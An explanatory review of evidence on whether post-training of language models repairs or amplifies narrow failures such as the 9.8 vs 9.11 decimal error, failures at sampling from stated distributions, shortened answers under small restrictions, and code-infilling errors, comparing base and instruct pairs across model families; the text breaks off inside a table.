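# Does instruction tuning repair or worsen specific model failures? Evidence from base and instruct pairs across model families

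## What base and instruct models are, and what comparing them measures

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Developers of open-weight models, whose numerical weights anyone can download and run, often release the same model in two forms. The base model has learned only to continue text. The instruct model is the same network after further training that makes it answer requests as an assistant. Llama 3.1 from Meta, Gemma from Google and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba all come in both forms and in several sizes.

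A pair consists of a base model and the instruct model of the same name, version and size. The two differ because of what happened between their releases, so researchers compare them to study how the further training affected a particular error. This comparison is impossible when the base model has not been released, as with Qwen 3 32B (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

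In pretraining, the first stage, the developer splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, whose training data is fully public, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage.

A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This continuation is reasonable because, as *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains, quiz questions tend to come in lists. This matters when comparing base and instruct models, because a base model can miss a question even when it has learned the answer.

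Post-training is everything the developer does from there to the instruct model. It usually has three steps.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce good responses to requests. One training example might pair the request "write a function that sorts a list of strings by length" with working code. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the developer normally computes the loss only on the response, so the model learns to write responses rather than requests. Strictly, instruction tuning means only this step, but most studies of base and instruct pairs use the term for all of post-training.

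Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between responses. For a user who is panicking about a presentation, the data might contain a blunt reply and a warmer one, with the warmer one labelled as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The judgements don't have to come from people. For part of their DPO data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one, assuming that the large model writes better.

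The third step, which some developers omit, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the answer to an arithmetic problem is 42, only attempts that end in 42 receive a reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical data mix, which combines two sets of mathematics problems with instructions whose completion a program can check.

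### One question, two inputs

The base and instruct models in a pair take different input formats. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation gives both. The base model's input is a start-of-text marker followed by the text, for example "What is the capital of France?", with nothing after it.

The instruct model receives the same question inside a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens and role labels. The template begins with a start marker and a header with the role "system", followed by two lines that give the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a marker that closes the turn. The next turn has a header with the role "user", the question and another closing marker. The template ends with a header with the role "assistant", and whatever the model writes after it is its answer. The instruct model is therefore still continuing a text,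 but one in which an answer nearly always comes next.

The base model cannot simply use the instruct model's chat template. According to PyTorch's documentation, Llama 3's extra special tokens are untrained in the base model, so they have no learned meaning there. Plain text, however, differs from the format used in the instruct model's post-training. Anyone who tests a pair has to choose a prompt format, and that choice can itself change the result.

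Both models produce text in the same way. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 6, 4 and 3. Their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4% at T = 1, and about 63%, 23% and 14% at T = 2. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same text, though in practice they can differ slightly. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tool-use tests at temperature 0 and still averaged three runs. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a researcher can score an answer that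 the model never wrote.

Greedy decoding can make a small difference between a base model and its instruct version look large. If a base model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and the wrong one 49%, it is right every time at temperature 0. If post-training then shifts two percentage points to the wrong answer, the instruct model is wrong every time. With sampling, accuracy would fall only from 51% to 49%.

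### A narrow failure and its four possible fates

A narrow failure is a single error that a researcher can describe in a sentence and count, such as making up information that is absent from the document a model was asked to summarise. Measuring its rate requires a set of prompts and a rule for what counts as failing. A benchmark score doesn't isolate a narrow failure because it averages over many abilities and many kinds of error.

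A base model and its instruct partner can have similar average scores but solve different problems. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pairs of code models from two families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. One of its tests, SAFIM, has 17,720 problems in which the model must fill a gap in a program. The smallest Qwen base model solved 39.6% of them and its instruct partner 40.2%, but about a fifth of the problems were solved by only one of the two models. Of these, the base model solved 1,696 and the instruct model 1,805.

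For a single failure, the comparison can come out in four ways. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Base model: failures per 100 prompts | Instruct model: failures per 100 prompts | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 40 | 10 | −30 points |
| Amplification | 20 | 35 | +15 points |
| New failure | 0 | 15 | +15 points |
| No change | 30 | 30 | 0 points |

The last column is the instruct model's failure rate minus the base model's. A negative number means repair. Amplification and a new failure can give the same number, so the difference is of little use without the base model's rate beside it.

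*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which made this kind of training standard, reports all four outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues used SFT and RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%, a repair. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement, so that failure was unchanged. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size, which is amplification. InstructGPT also began hedging on simple questions, a new failure. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had instructed human raters to reward humility about what one knows.

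Hedging has the weakest evidence of the four, because it was illustrated with chosen prompts and no rate was given. Whether tuning repaired anything also depends on how failure is defined. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 wrote that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, then listed some possibilities. Tuning repaired the failure if failing means stating something absurd, but changed nothing if it means not giving the obvious answer.

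### Comparing two families

Subtracting family B's pair difference from family A's shows how much the effect of tuning differs between the two families. Suppose tuning changes an error rate from 40% to 10% in family A and from 20% to 25% in family B. The pair differences are −30 and +5 percentage points, so the families differ by 35 points.

In the largest models Chang and colleagues studied, the failure rate, meaning the share of SAFIM problems left unsolved, rose from 30.3% in the base model to 42.6% in the instruct model for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair, and from 35.7% to 89.0% for the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek pair. The pair differences are +12.3 and +53.2 points, a gap of about 41 points between the families. Some of that gap may come from formatting, because Chang and colleagues could not guarantee that their clean-up of the outputs caught every badly formatted but otherwise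 usable answer.

The base model's failure rate limits how much improvement a comparison can show. A base model that fails on 5% of prompts can improve by at most five percentage points, so a family with a good base will show little repair however well its developer tuned it. Relative changes do not solve this, because a fall from 2% to 1% halves the failure rate but may reflect a single prompt in a test of 100.

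The difference between a base model and its instruct version measures the effect of the developer's whole post-training pipeline, and each developer has its own. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, while Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million for the instruct version of Olmo 3. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped to develop, uses about a million instruction examples, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short run of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 alternates between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning over four stages. Some newer recipes train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. Lambert judges that recipes "still vary widely across models", so two families that have both had "instruction tuning" may have been trained in very different ways.

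Strictly speaking, a base model is trained only on ordinary text, but such models may be rarer than the name suggests. Late in the training of the Olmo 3 base, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Olmo 3 Instruct then began its SFT from a checkpoint already fine-tuned to reason at length, rather than directly from the base model. Its training data includes answers from Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, so it can also pick up quirks from other model families.

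Comparing a pair also shows only the net result of all these steps. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 at the end of training. Someone with only the two released models would see neither the gain nor the larger loss. Most developers publish no intermediate stages and little about their data. When results differ between two families, the cause may be the base models, the data, the training method or some combination, and the released pairs alone cannot show which.

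### Two simple expectations

A natural guess is that instruction tuning corrects the errors of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues argue that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so a model trained on the first will make things up or ignore requests, and training on the second should correct this. On Lambert's "elicitation" view, much of the ability is already in the base model and post-training draws it out, which also supports this guess.

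In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and found that a tuned model's performance on a task correlates with its base model's performance when the base gets worked examples in the prompt. Tuning supplies far more practice than a few examples can, so they looked at correlations instead of comparing scores directly, which would be unfair. If they are right, there is a limit to what tuning can change, and an error that comes from a gap in pretraining should often survive it.

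The opposite guess is that tuning weakens or removes abilities the model already had, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest interventions did not hurt large models' performance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether RLHF compromises large models' capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues did find losses on tasks including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text back into the RLHF stage removed much of the loss but not all.

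More recent work suggests that the size of the tax depends heavily on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the effect of one DPO recipe on three tasks over eight training runs. Scores fell by 0.55 points on information extraction, which was too little to detect, by 3.52 on producing structured data, and by 30.16 on a routing task that required a short label. An average would hide these differences. The preference data favoured long answers, and scores fell most on the task furthest from that style.

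The same training run can also improve a model in one way and weaken it in another. When Verma applied reinforcement learning to small models, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The models became more reliable at what they could already do, but the range of problems they could solve at all shrank slightly.

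Each guess, taken as a general rule, implies that the pair difference always has the same sign, negative if tuning repairs failures and positive if it weakens abilities. Neither allows the sign to depend on the model family, but tuning nearly removed an error in comparing decimals in Gemma models and slightly increased it in Llama models.

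## One wrong answer in six models: 9.8 against 9.11

The decimal result comes from a single question, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The correct answer is 9.8, because 9.8 equals 9.80, but some language models answer 9.11. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied this error almost entirely in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sandoval compared base and instruct models only in a small appendix table, included to see how common the error was in other models.

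### The same question in three formats

Sandoval put the question to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three formats, with 1,000 runs of each at temperature 0.

| Format | What surrounds the question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Answer:" after it, on the same line | 0% |
| Q&A | "Q:" before it and "A:" on the next line | 100% |
| Chat | The special tokens for a user's turn and an assistant's turn | 95% |

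So the model can produce the right answer, and changing a few characters around the question is enough to lose it.

To find out where the format has its effect, Sandoval copied parts of the computation from one run into another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention step that moves information between tokens and a second step that processes each token separately. The attention step has 32 heads, each with its own pattern of how much to draw on each earlier token. When Sandoval copied the attention patterns of layer 10 from a run in the simple format into a run in the Q&A format, the model answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. Copying the patterns the other way made it answer wrongly in the simple format. Copying the attention of layer 9 or 11 did not fix the error, and copying the output of a whole layer made the model produce gibberish.

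The two-way swap is reasonable evidence that attention in layer 10 carries the effect of the format, at least for this question. Sandoval also claims that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while seven never are and odd-numbered heads never work. This is harder to accept. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, because a layer adds up their outputs regardless of order. Sandoval writes that he tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, but he says he ran one prompt at a time and used four to five hours of computing time in total. His introduction also contradicts the claim by stating that the repair needs all 32 heads.

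A related study does not support a general rule about even heads either. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter when a model compares two four-digit whole numbers. The most important ones were odd-numbered in all four Qwen models they tested, and even-numbered in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In the Llama model, the head was in layer 15, not layer 10. The study used a different task, so it is not a replication of Sandoval's work.

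NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, states that the repair improved accuracy by 60%. In Sandoval's paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that he had to replace before the repair worked.

### Numbers as strings of digits

To explain why a model would get such an easy question wrong, Sandoval starts from the theory that language models store a number as separate digits rather than as a quantity. The evidence comes from Levy and Geva's (2024) study of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*.

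Levy and Geva first looked at the kinds of mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, with one digit wrong and the rest right. A model that added numbers as quantities should instead produce near misses, such as 831 or 834 when the answer is 833. They also had the model compare pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit. It got 6% of pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed, although a model comparing quantities should find the hundreds easiest.

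They then looked for digits inside the network with probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activations. Levy and Geva placed the ten digits around a circle, with the digit t at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that each digit is 36 degrees from the next and 9 is beside 0. For each digit position, they trained a probe to map the activations to the right point on the circle. On average across all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

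They also tested whether the model uses these digits. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle changes it by 5, so moving the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They made this change inside Llama 3 8B while it computed the number plus zero. The model gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with less than 1% for a method that edits the value as a whole. The digits therefore affect the answer, but the low success rate means the model may also use other representations.

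A model that stores only digits has to line up the decimal places. For 9.8 and 9.11, it should compare the 8 with the first 1. If it compares 8 with 11, it will choose 9.11. The way a model splits numbers into tokens could encourage this mistake. According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B uses tokens of several digits, while Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B use one token per digit. Llama therefore receives the end of 9.11 as the single token "11". Ni's survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar error, ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to tokenisation.

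This explanation has two problems. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so extending it to decimals is a guess. They also acknowledge that models may hold other representations of the same number, and later work has found some. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from waves can very accurately recover a whole number's value from a model's input embeddings, the vectors that stand for its tokens. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends this result to the internal layers of six models from three families.

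Models can give the wrong answer even when their internal activations encode which number is larger. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked questions that mix two notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 55% correctly, close to chance, but a simple classifier they trained on the model's activations picked the larger number 95% of the time.

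This fits Sandoval's results better than an explanation based on digits alone. The digits of 9.8 and 9.11 are the same in all three formats, so they cannot explain why the answer changes. The format may affect whether the model uses a comparison it has already made. Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on their questions, and average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, so a large repair through further training is possible in principle.

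### The six pairs

Sandoval's appendix gives error rates for the base and instruct versions of six models. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, show the difference between each pair's error rates and how far the base model's rate could have risen before reaching 100%.

| Pair | Base error | Instruct error | Difference | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 90% | 95% | +5 points | 10 points |
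| Gemma-1B | 85% | 10% | −75 points | 15 points |
| Gemma-2B | 80% | 5% | −75 points | 20 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 100% | +5 points | 5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 70% | +10 points | 40 points |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 25% | +5 points | 80 points |

The error rate fell by 75 points in both Gemma pairs and rose by 5 or 10 points in the other four. Sandoval concludes that instruction tuning, in the loose sense of all post-training, appears to fix the error in Gemma and makes it worse in Llama. The two claims have very different amounts of evidence behind them, and problems with the table affect both.

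### Percentages that ten runs cannot give

Sandoval writes that he used the same prompt for every model and ran each one ten times at temperature 0. Ten runs can only give error rates in multiples of 10%, so they cannot produce a rate of 95%.

Five of the twelve percentages are impossible for this reason: the base rates for Gemma-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the instruct rates for Pythia-160M, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-70B is the only pair without an impossible percentage.

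The table's error rates are also strange for runs at temperature 0. All ten runs should give the same answer, so each rate should be 0% or 100%, but only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 100%, fits this. It would be odd for the other eleven models to all vary between runs, though a near-tie between two tokens can occasionally cause this. Sandoval also reports using settings meant to make every run identical, and describes his main outcomes as 0% or 100% with "no intermediate values observed".

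A rise of 5 points would be half a run out of ten, which is impossible. The figures would make sense if he had run 20 different prompts once each, or drawn 20 random samples from each model. Either could be a reasonable experiment, but neither matches his description. With 20 prompts, the rise would mean one more question wrong, while with 20 samples it could easily be chance.

The main experiments have a related weakness. Sandoval gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair, based on 1,000 successful trials. That interval is valid only if the trials are independent, but they all ran the same prompt at temperature 0. They mostly show that the software gives repeatable results, and provide almost no evidence about how the repair would work on other questions.

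### Little room to get worse

The Llama-3.1-8B base model was already wrong 95% of the time, so its error rate could rise by at most 5 points, and it did, to 100%. This is a ceiling effect, in which a score near its maximum can rise only slightly, even if the model changes a lot.

Suppose that 9.8 and 9.11 are the only possible answers, and that a base model gives 9.11 a probability of 73%. Further training raises this to 99.3%. At temperature 0 both models are always wrong, so the error rate stays at 100%. With random sampling it rises by about 26 percentage points. The odds of the wrong answer go from roughly 3 to 1 to roughly 140 to 1, and their natural logarithm goes from about 1 to about 5. Log odds have no upper limit, so they would show the change even when the error rate is already 100%.

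The same +5 point difference can therefore mean different things. Llama-3.1-8B rose by the maximum possible, while Mistral-7B rose by 5 of a possible 80 points, so the table can't show whether Llama-3.1-8B got much worse.

Four of the six base models, including both Gemmas, had error rates of 80% or more. With rates that high, the test can easily detect repair but can barely detect amplification. The two Gemmas' error rates could have risen by at most 15 and 20 points.

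Llama-3.1-70B had more room to get worse, and the rise in its error rate from 60% to 70% is the best evidence in the table that tuning made Llama worse. According to Sandoval's description, that rise amounts to one extra wrong answer in ten runs of the same prompt. The error rate also rose in the other three pairs outside Gemma, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all four would rise by chance one time in sixteen.

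### Which prompt, and which models?

Sandoval does not state which of the three formats he used for the table, and the format could determine the result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made no errors in the simple format. If he had used that format and the base model had still failed 95% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B would show a repair of 95 points, larger than that of either Gemma model. The base model might also have improved in the simple format, but there are no figures for it.

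The rest of the paper doesn't settle the question, because it describes the formats inconsistently. In the main text, the "Q: ... A:" prompt always fails, but in an appendix Sandoval labels the same prompt "simple format" and presents it as the one that always works. This may be a labelling mistake. He also gives the error rate in the chat format as 95% in the results section but 100% in the introduction and the appendix.

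It is also unclear how far the error extends beyond the numbers 9.8 and 9.11. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Numbers | Simple format | Q&A format | Did the repair work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | No error to repair |
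| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | No |

Only two of the five pairs show the error, and the repair worked on one of them. Sandoval nevertheless reports a success rate of 80%, or four of the five.

The three pairs that the model got right are strong evidence against the idea that it reads the digits after the point as a whole number. If it did, it would choose 8.12 over 8.7, because 12 is greater than 7, and it would fail on 7.85 and 3.25 in the same way. The model may instead have trouble with 9.11 in particular. Sandoval describes an experiment on the same question by Transluce, an AI research lab, which found that neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses were active on this number, and that suppressing them reduced the error rate by 21%. The lab could search for these neurons because *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024)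 had described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so the association could push the model towards the wrong answer. If so, the six-model table measures the effect of tuning on one unusual number rather than on comparing decimals.

Two of the six pairs are doubtful for another reason. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Pythia, released the models for research without an official instruct version. Its *pythia 160m seed1*, the documentation for a sister model of the same size, lists "Not instruction-tuned" as a limitation. The documentation for a smaller model, *pythia 70m*, rules out using any of the suite for interactions with people. Other researchers have fine-tuned Pythia-160M, and one version, *pythia 160m helpful sft* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), had a single pass of supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful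 conversations. Sandoval does not identify the instruct model he tested, so this row may compare EleutherAI's base model with somebody else's fine-tuned version.

The Gemma-1B row is also puzzling. Sandoval refers to "Gemma-1 models" and cites Google's report on the first generation of Gemma, but that generation had models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Google's first general-purpose Gemma with 1 billion parameters was part of Gemma 3, released in 2025. If Sandoval used that model, his two Gemma pairs come from different generations with different post-training. That would make their agreement more interesting, but he would need to confirm which model he used.

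Sandoval acknowledges that he studied the mechanism in only one model, that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, and that he did not trace how the specialised heads arise during training. He does not discuss the problems with the six-model table. He links to his code, but his address for the saved activations still contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". He posted the paper on 26 August 2025, and there seems to be no corrected version, replication or published reply.

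### What is worth retesting

The fall in Gemma's error rate is too large to be explained by a few counting errors. If all four Gemma percentages were wrong by 20 points, or two runs in ten, and always in the direction that exaggerates the repair, the error rate would still have fallen by 35 points in both pairs. A mistake in the prompts or in the choice of models could still explain the result. The result is a good reason to test Gemma again.

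The table gives no sound evidence that tuning made Llama worse. Wrong answers rose by half a run in the 8B model, where a ceiling limited the increase, and by one run in the 70B model. Depending on the format, tuning may have amplified the error, left it unchanged or even repaired it.

A better test would need many pairs of numbers, because a model can get a single question right for the wrong reason. Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the numbers were. In Sandoval's question the correct answer comes first, so a model with that habit would always be wrong, and one that always chose the first number would always be right. Four questions are enough to tell several such habits apart:

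| How the model chooses | 9.8 or 9.11? | 9.11 or 9.8? | 9.1 or 9.85? | 9.85 or 9.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By value | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Treats the digits after the point as a whole number | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Always chooses the first number | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always chooses the second number | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Always chooses the number with fewer digits | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

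A Gemma model tested only on the first question would look repaired even if tuning had merely switched its usual answer from the second number to the first.

The retest could use a few hundred pairs of numbers arranged this way, some with 9.11 and many without. Both the base and the instruct model would answer every question in the simple and Q&A formats, and the instruct model would also answer in its chat template. One run per question at temperature 0 is enough, since the variety has to come from the questions. The researcher should count missing or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Recording the probabilities of both numbers would show changes that don't appear in the error rate when it is near 0% or 100%.

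For Gemma, the main thing to test is whether the repair holds across formats and for numbers other than 9.8 and 9.11. For Llama, the most useful test questions would be ones the base model gets wrong about half the time, so that the error rate has equal room to rise or fall.

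## Failures that grew worse in every family tested

Some of Sandoval's six pairs improved with instruction tuning and others got worse. For several other failures, researchers who compared two or more families found that the instruct models did worse in every family. Their tests cover random choice, answers written under a small restriction, gaps in computer programs, and how well confidence matches accuracy.

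### Choosing at random

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer a survey question as that person, and repeat this for many imaginary people. The method works only if the answers vary the way real people's answers do.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models can vary their answers on request. They told each model how often each option should come up, asked for a single choice, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 split between two options, an even spread over five options, and two uneven spreads over five options.

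Their measure of failure was the total variation distance between the model's choices and the target:

distance = ½ × sum over all options of |observed share − target share|

A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five options and the model picks the same option in all 200 calls. That option is 0.8 above its target share and the other four are each 0.2 below theirs, so the distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.80. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 0.80. A perfect random source would score about 0.06, because 200 draws rarely split evenly among the five options.

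| Pair | Mean distance, base | Mean distance, instruct | Targets missed by more than 0.20, base | Targets missed by more than 0.20, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A second run with a different random seed gave similar means. All three base models also missed both of the uneven five-option targets, with distances of 0.30 to 0.37, so instruction tuning amplified an existing failure.

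The instruct models did not all fail in the same way. Qwen's five distances are exactly what a model would score if it always chose the most likely option, or one of those tied for most likely. Mistral instead favored unlikely options on one target, where the two outer options should each come up 40% of the time and the middle three should share the remaining 20%. Its distance there was 0.73, which is possible only if at least 73% of its choices were middle options.

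Llama improved on one target, the 70/30 split, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02, as close as random sampling allows. Its distance on the fair coin rose from 0.05 to 0.41, which means about 91 of every 100 flips landed on the same side.

The base models received three worked examples before the request, while the instruct models received only the request, in their chat template. This explains some of the difference between the Qwen versions, but not most of it. When Jang and colleagues gave both versions the three-example prompt, the distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning, since Mistral's developer describes that model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning only. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the distance grew with every stage of post-training.

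### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

The same models do far better when they have to describe the distribution. Jang and colleagues studied this mainly in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its mean distance over the five targets was 0.52 when it made one choice per call, but 0.03 when it listed 20 choices or stated the probabilities.

GPT-4o wrote ten lists for each target, and the items were in almost the same order every time, so the lists are not random samples. The model was writing a sequence with the right proportions, which requires counting rather than chance. When Jang and colleagues cut the list to a single item, the failure returned.

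When the model makes one choice per call, the variety has to come from the next-token probabilities. For a 70/30 split, the logits of the two options should differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In GPT-4o they differed by 14.75, which makes the first option about 2.5 million times as likely as the second. Producing a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

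Giving the model a procedure did not help either. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down a random number between 0 and 1, then choose option A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time.

GPT-4o has no public base model, but Jang and colleagues also had both versions of Llama-3.1-8B write lists. The mean distance was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the instruct model. Post-training therefore made Llama worse at sampling from the same five targets and, if anything, slightly better at describing them.

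The difference matters for surveys. When GPT-4o answered 100 questions from American opinion polls in the role of 100 different people, its answers had a mean distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the results directly.

### Answers under a small restriction

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. Models answered each question first without restrictions and then under one of eight, such as using no commas, no bullet points or not using the word "the". GPT-4o compared the two answers and scored each for comprehensiveness from 1 to 10.

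| Pair | Change under restriction, base | Change under restriction, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.1% | −48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5% | −25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −11.2% | −17.4% |

Ten human raters, who did not know which answer was restricted, confirmed the losses in the instruct models, finding drops of 17% to 47%. In a smaller check, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals. Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines had 402 words in seven numbered steps. When Qwen could not use the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

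Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to write a full answer under a restriction. On ten questions, they had each model answer freely, then rewrite its answer to obey the restriction. Llama's restricted answers were 49% of the original length when it had to obey from the start and 96% when it rewrote a free answer. Mistral went from 52% to 91% and Qwen from 13% to 59%. The models can therefore write much longer restricted answers than they normally do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rewriting prompt told the model to stay comprehensive and the original prompt did not.

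Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, in the loose sense, teaches models a small set of templates for good answers, so when a restriction blocks part of a template, the model has no other way to write a full answer and writes a short one. This would explain why Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 when they told it only to leave out openers such as "Certainly!"

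The effect of banning semicolons is harder to explain in this way. The ban cut Qwen's score by 41.5%, even though an ordinary explanation hardly needs semicolons. Any restriction may be enough to trigger the short style, even one that blocks nothing the model would have written.

The comparison with base models is the weakest part of the study. The Llama and Qwen instruct models obeyed the restrictions about 95% of the time, but the study reports no compliance rate for any base model. A base model that ignores a ban on commas will write much the same answer as it would without the ban, so it will lose no points. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since they were about 6 without restrictions, compared with 8.3 to 9.0 for the instruct models.

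The difference is small in Mistral, whose base model lost more than its instruct model under three of the eight restrictions. With "the" banned, for example, the base model lost 24% and the instruct model lost 20%. The evidence that tuning made this failure worse is strong for Qwen, moderate for Llama and weak for Mistral.

### Filling a gap in a program

Chang and colleagues compared seven pairs of code models and found that the instruct versions were mostly worse at filling gaps in programs. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder pair and the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder pair, they sorted 50 failures per model on each test by cause. One cause was redundant code, such as an extra function after the missing line.

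On HumanEval Infilling, where the model supplies one missing line of a short Python program, redundant code rose from 10% to 48% of the sampled failures in Qwen and from 42% to 94% in DeepSeek. These shares can rise even if a model writes no more redundant code than before, because it may make fewer mistakes of other kinds. Estimating how often the problem occurs requires multiplying each share by the model's overall failure rate.

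| Test and family | All failures, base → instruct | Redundant code as a share of failures | Redundant code per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling, Qwen | 29.1% → 38.1% | 10% → 48% | 3 → 18 |
| HumanEval Infilling, DeepSeek | 32.2% → 53.1% | 42% → 94% | 14 → 50 |
| SAFIM, Qwen | 52.1% → 53.7% | 22% → 22% | 11 → 12 |
| SAFIM, DeepSeek | 39.7% → 76.4% | 10% → 58% | 4 → 44 |
| ClassEval Completion, Qwen | 64.2% → 41.7% | 6% → 48% | 4 → 20 |
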